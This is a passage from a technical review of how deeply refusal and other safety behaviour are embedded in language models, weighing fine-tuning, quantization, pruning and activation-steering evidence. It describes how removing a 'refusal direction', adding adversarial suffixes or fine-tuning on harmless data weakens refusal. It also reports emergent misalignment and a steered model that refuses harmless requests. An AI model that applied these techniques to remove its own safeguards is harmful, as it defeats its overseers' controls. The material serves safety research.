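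Fine-tuning on harmless math weakened SafeLM's safety far less than SmolLM2's. The gap remained in a harder test on a different set of requests. SafeLM complied with 40.8% of them after fine-tuning on data that was two-fifths harmful, while SmolLM2 complied with 38.4% after fine-tuning on harmless math alone.

SafeLM is also a much weaker model, which may account for some of its lead. It scored 26.6% on a four-choice knowledge test, barely above guessing, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. It solved 5.3% of grade-school math problems, while SmolLM2 solved 31.8%. A weak model may fail to write anything a judge would count as harmful help. Weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because the student that learned on-policy from SafeLM kept much of SafeLM's safety and performed about as well as SmolLM2.

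The comparison also does not isolate the effect of timing. Safety pretraining used far more safety-related text than the later training, and the text was more varied. A developer who added the same amount afterwards might get a similar result.

### Aimed and aimless changes

Fine-tuning searches for a route back to the earlier behavior, because every step follows the slope of the training loss. A rounding error has no such target. For small changes, the difference is easy to estimate. Let g list the sensitivity of a behavior to each of d weights, and let r be the total size of a change. A change that points straight along g shifts the behavior by about r‖g‖, while a random change typically shifts it by

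r‖g‖ / √d.

In a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so a perfectly aimed change has 84,000 times the effect of a random one of equal size.

Rounding partly makes up for this difference by changing the weights more. In the model that Mishra and Mehreen measured, unlearning changed the weights by 0.00003 on average, while rounding with a step of 0.02 changes them by about 0.005, more than 150 times as much. The direction of the changes still matters much more than their size in this calculation. Fine-tuning's advantage is smaller in practice because its data rarely target the tested behavior exactly, and rounding errors are not perfectly random.

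Refusal can pass a compression test but fail a fine-tuning test. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept nearly all of its safety score after 4-bit rounding with AWQ, but less of it with GPTQ. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version on randomly chosen harmless examples, harmful compliance rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. The two studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that refusal can survive a large disturbance to the weights and still be easy to weaken by fine-tuning.

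A behavior could also look shallow under compression but deep under further fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a model to write every answer twice in an exact template. Such formatting was very fragile in Wang and Bagci's experiments, so heavy compression might destroy the habit early. Brief fine-tuning on unrelated text that uses the template would not remove it, although training aimed directly at removing it might succeed quickly.

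The two tests are most likely to give the same result when the fine-tuning changes are very small. Zhang and colleagues attributed the return of forgotten text after 4-bit rounding to low learning rates, and Jain and colleagues found that old abilities were easiest to revive by pruning after fine-tuning at low rates. Higher rates made the change more durable in both cases, at least in some settings. But a change large enough to survive rounding can still leave the old ability recoverable. The grammar-trained networks recovered theirs even after fine-tuning at the highest rate.

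Researchers could use SafeLM and SmolLM2 to test whether compression reveals the same difference as fine-tuning. They would compress both models, add matched perturbations, and compare changes in refusal at similar margins and on requests both models can fulfill. Shang and colleagues leave pruning and quantization to future work.

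## What internal representations show about depth

Compression and further fine-tuning both change a model's weights, and researchers then judge from its replies how deeply a behavior is encoded. They can also look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. At each token, every layer adds its output to a vector of several thousand numbers, so the model's state after any layer is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

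### Reading and intervention

Researchers use activations as evidence in two ways. They can read the activations, by training a probe or measuring how far they lie along some direction, and check whether the result predicts the behavior. They can also intervene, by changing the activations while the model runs, and check whether the behavior changes.

Successfully reading information from a point in the network shows that the information is present there, but the behavior may not depend on it. For example, accurate probes on attention heads were poor at identifying the weights behind refusal. Intervening on a signal gives stronger evidence. If removing the signal stops refusal, refusal depended on it under those conditions. If adding it causes a refusal, it was enough to trigger one in a network that was otherwise working.

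An intervention on a model's activations needs a control, because any large change can disturb the model. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) illustrates this with 13 selected cases in which refusal had failed. Moving the activations along a refusal-related direction restored refusal in 11 of them, while an equally large move in a random direction restored it in one.

Reading and intervention give evidence about different senses of depth. Reading can show whether a model represents harm in situations unlike its training examples, which is part of generality. Intervention tests separability, and neither method measures stability.

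### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then took the difference:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

Each layer and token position gives a different r, so they selected one for each model by its effect on refusal.

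Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), which has length 5. The position of an activation along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, which gives 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one. A new request at (2, 4) has a position of 4.4, past the midpoint of 3.9, so a reading would predict refusal.

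To intervene, a researcher could add r to the activation of a harmless request at (1, 2), moving its position along r from 2.2 to 7.2. Adding (−4, 3), which has the same length as r but is perpendicular to it, would leave the position at 2.2. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to r, so adding a random vector of the same length tests whether the size of the change alone could explain the result.

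When Arditi and colleagues added r, the models refused even harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the component along r, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. In the largest model of each family, scores on knowledge, science and math tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original, but scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1 to 3.5 points. By the separability measure, refusal in these models is shallow, which agrees with the pruning experiments.

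The direction did not account for all refusals. Even with it removed, the smallest Llama 2 model complied with only 22.6% of a second set of harmful requests when given its standard system prompt. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes its effect, and that the direction might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

### More than one direction

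Later work found a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive mixtures also controlled refusal. The weakest mixtures had less effect as the number of directions grew.

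Perpendicular directions can still influence each other. If a later layer copies the signal along one direction into another, removing the first also weakens the second. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this interference, then searched for directions that left each other unchanged through all the layers. They found several, each of which affected refusal more than a random direction did. All of the searches used the same target replies, which may have limited how much the resulting mechanisms could differ.

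The experiments suggest that the several independent directions for refusal are more like separate points at which it can fail than backups that make it sturdier. Removing a single direction weakened refusal, but it would have changed little if the others were backups.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned crime or hate speech, and others requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on the refusal rate. On a test set built so that the model originally refused half of the harmless prompts, every direction raised that share to at least 93%. The wording of the refusals varied by direction, with one producing moral objections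 and another statements that the model isn't human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise finds that directions for "I don't know" refusals and safety refusals affect the stated reason as well as the refusal rate.

Part of this similarity follows from the geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a push of length 10 along one is also a push of length 5 along the other. Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into simpler features. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, and each also had features tied to its subject or style.

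### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represented harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate harmfulness direction. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, the activations at the first point resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second point they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted.

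That is reading evidence, and it could also be explained by the model misjudging the requests it accepted. An intervention described in the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* helps rule this out. The researchers appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so recognizing harm called for an agreeable word. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly," while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No." A push toward refusing words would itself favor "No," so the second result does not prove that the model's judgment stayed the same, but the contrast between the results shows that the two directions play different roles.

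Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. This suggests that the training reversed how the models responded to harmful requests but did not affect their ability to detect harm. Consistent with this, Orgad and colleagues found that models that could no longer write harmful replies after pruning could still explain why a request was harmful.

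According to *HARC* (2026), one jailbreak method suppresses the refusal signal in the prompt and leaves the harmfulness signal intact, while another does roughly the reverse. With both methods, both signals return strongly once the model is writing its harmful reply, but too late to change the reply. This fits the finding that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

### Whether one direction means a shallow rule

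It is tempting to conclude that a behavior controlled by one direction must be superficial. But any choice between two next tokens comes down to one direction at the end of the network. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure" is

(u_Sorry − u_Sure) · x,

where x is the final activation and each u is a fixed list of weights for that token. This would hold even for a model that weighed the user's purpose with great care. A single direction earlier in the network is less inevitable, but it may still only carry the verdict of a much larger computation.

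It matters what moves activations along the direction. A crude keyword rule and a careful judgment of harm could both do so, and intervening on the direction would have the same effect in either case. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the requests and see which changes in meaning or wording moved the activations.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do. This suggests that several detectors feed into one shared decision. That decision would be a compact general rule, much like the single stored bit in the earlier thought experiment, and so would be shallow in the information and separability senses but deep in the generality sense.

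Fine-tuning may not have created the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. If fine-tuning mostly strengthened an existing pathway, the weight change ΔW could be small and easy to reverse, even though the pathway came from pretraining.

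### The refusal direction after compression

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed the refusal direction in two Llama chat models before and after compression. They compressed the models with 8-bit rounding, AWQ and two kinds of pruning to 50% sparsity. Every compressed model still had a direction that caused refusals when added and weakened them when removed. The table compares each new direction with the original. A suffix is a string added to a request to get around refusal.

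| Model and compression | Cosine with original direction | Complied, plain requests (%) | Complied, with suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| AWQ | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.351 | 17 | 13 |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.539 | 17 | 24 |
| Smallest weights removed | 0.337 | 60 | 35 |
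| Llama 3 8B, none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.990 | not reported | not reported |
| AWQ | 0.994 | not reported | not reported |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.732 | 1 | 4 |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.902 | 4 | 13 |

Quantization left the direction almost unchanged, while pruning altered it. In most of the pruned models, the most effective direction also came from a different layer or token position than before pruning. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

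The behavioral results give that explanation little support. Two of the pruned Llama 2 models have almost the same cosine, 0.351 and 0.337, but one complied with 17% of plain requests and the other with 60%. In both Llama models, the Wanda version with the lower cosine kept more of its refusals when requests had a suffix. The compliance measure was also crude. It counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, so some of the 60% may have been incoherent text. Chhabra and Khalili relied mainly on work by Hong and colleagues for evidence about the safety of quantized models, but that work did not measure refusal.

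The low cosines are also hard to interpret because the selection procedure picks the best of many candidate vectors, and two candidates may be almost equally good. A small disturbance could then change which one is selected, and the cosine would compare vectors from different layers or tokens. The selected position stayed the same in only one pruned model, Llama 3 calibrated on ordinary instructions, and its cosine was 0.902. Comparing the original and compressed models at a fixed layer and token would show how much the direction itself had turned.

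Chhabra and Khalili then adjusted one layer of each pruned model to strengthen its output along the original direction. Accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 2 points. In the Llama 2 model pruned of its smallest weights, compliance with plain requests fell from 60% to about 48%. That recovered roughly a quarter of the 44 points lost to pruning, so most of the damage must lie elsewhere or need a stronger repair.

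In the Llama 2 model calibrated on refusals, the same adjustment lowered compliance from 17% to about 10%, which is below the original model's 16%, so it did more than undo the effect of pruning. A push toward refusal might lower compliance in any model, whether or not pruning had damaged its refusal direction. Applying the adjustment to the unpruned model and counting refusals of harmless requests would help show whether it repairs damage from pruning or makes models refuse more in general.

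### Danger signals at 4 bits

*Silent Alarm* examines whether quantization damages models' ability to recognize danger, using six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Just before each reply began, the researchers used the activations at each layer to estimate which words the model was ready to output. They then counted how many of the top 100 words were on a fixed list of terms for refusal, risk and illegality.

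The comparison used 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones that sounded alarming. The separation score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A separate model graded the replies.

| Model | Separation, 16 → 4 bits | Harmful replies (%), 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
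| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4 → 87.5 |

At 8 bits, separation changed by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, it fell clearly only in Qwen3-1.7B, but that model gave slightly fewer harmful replies. At 4 bits, the ordinary Qwen models also showed more words of compliance on dangerous prompts relative to harmless ones. The researchers describe this as the main vulnerability of quantized models, but harmful replies did not increase in any of the three. Internal changes of this size are therefore not enough to predict a change in behavior.

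The model with extra safety training had excellent separation, yet a third of its replies counted as harmful. The researchers attribute this to grading errors rather than to recognition without refusal. The model tends to say that a request is illegal and then offer a safe alternative, and the grader often mistook those longer answers for harmful help.

In the model without its refusal direction, separation was close to chance. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal survives the loss of refusal. The word list may explain the difference. It includes words of refusal and illegality, so the count partly measures what the model is about to output. Removing refusal can therefore lower the count even if the model still represents the request as harmful.

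Rounding this model to 4 bits restored some of the separation. The researchers suggest that removing the direction was a precise edit to the weights, which rounding partly erased, much as rounding can erase unlearning. If so, the part of the edit that rounding erased had little effect on behavior, because harmful replies fell by only 9 out of 313.

### Shared components in misaligned models

In emergent misalignment, a model behaves badly even on harmless requests, so the fault more likely lies in how the network chooses an answer than in how it recognizes danger. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network responsible. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each copy from pairs of good and bad answers.

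They then took each attention head's output from a misaligned copy, placed it in the original model, and measured how far the activations moved in the misalignment direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random and independent, about 0.001 heads would be expected to do so. But the copies share a base model, so a head that strongly influences later layers could rank highly for each of them.

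A high rank shows only that a head changes the activations. To test the heads' effect on behavior, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model and sampled new answers. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
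| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers remained coherent. In the medical copy, replacing random heads as a control produced about a third of the drop. Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another recovered 59% to 119% of those heads' effect on how strongly a model preferred a prewritten bad answer, so the heads seem to function similarly in each copy.

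These results come from nine prompts and one base model. A head's output also depends on the computation before it, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning changed the weights of those heads. Still, the results are consistent with the pruning evidence that a broad behavior can depend on a few removable parts.

### What an unchanged direction leaves open

A cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose that, in the two-number example, compression moves the harmful average from (4, 5) to (2.5, 3) and leaves the harmless average at (1, 1). The difference between the averages shrinks from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), which points the same way, so the cosine is 1. But the length of the difference has halved from 5 to 2.5, and the model may no longer refuse many harmful requests.

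Behavior can change even if both averages stay the same. If compression alters later layers so that refusal starts at 5 instead of 3.9, the model answers the request at 4.4. Kaya found the opposite mismatch, where rounding moved activations along the refusal direction in copies whose behavior did not change. Whether the direction changed is therefore weak evidence of whether refusal survived.

Representation analysis is more useful once a compression test has found a failure. A researcher could run the original and compressed models on the same harmful requests and compare the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal and the replies. They could then restore one signal at a time to its original strength, using random changes of the same size as a control. If restoring the harmfulness signal brings back the refusals, compression damaged the model's detection of harm. If only restoring the refusal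 signal does, the damage lies between detecting harm and producing the refusal signal. If neither works, the damage is probably later in the model's processing.

What a failure shows about depth depends on where compression damaged the model. A model's ability to recognize harm probably comes largely from pretraining. If a 4-bit copy complies because it no longer recognizes harmful requests, it may have lost none of what refusal training added, so its failure would be poor evidence that the training was shallow.
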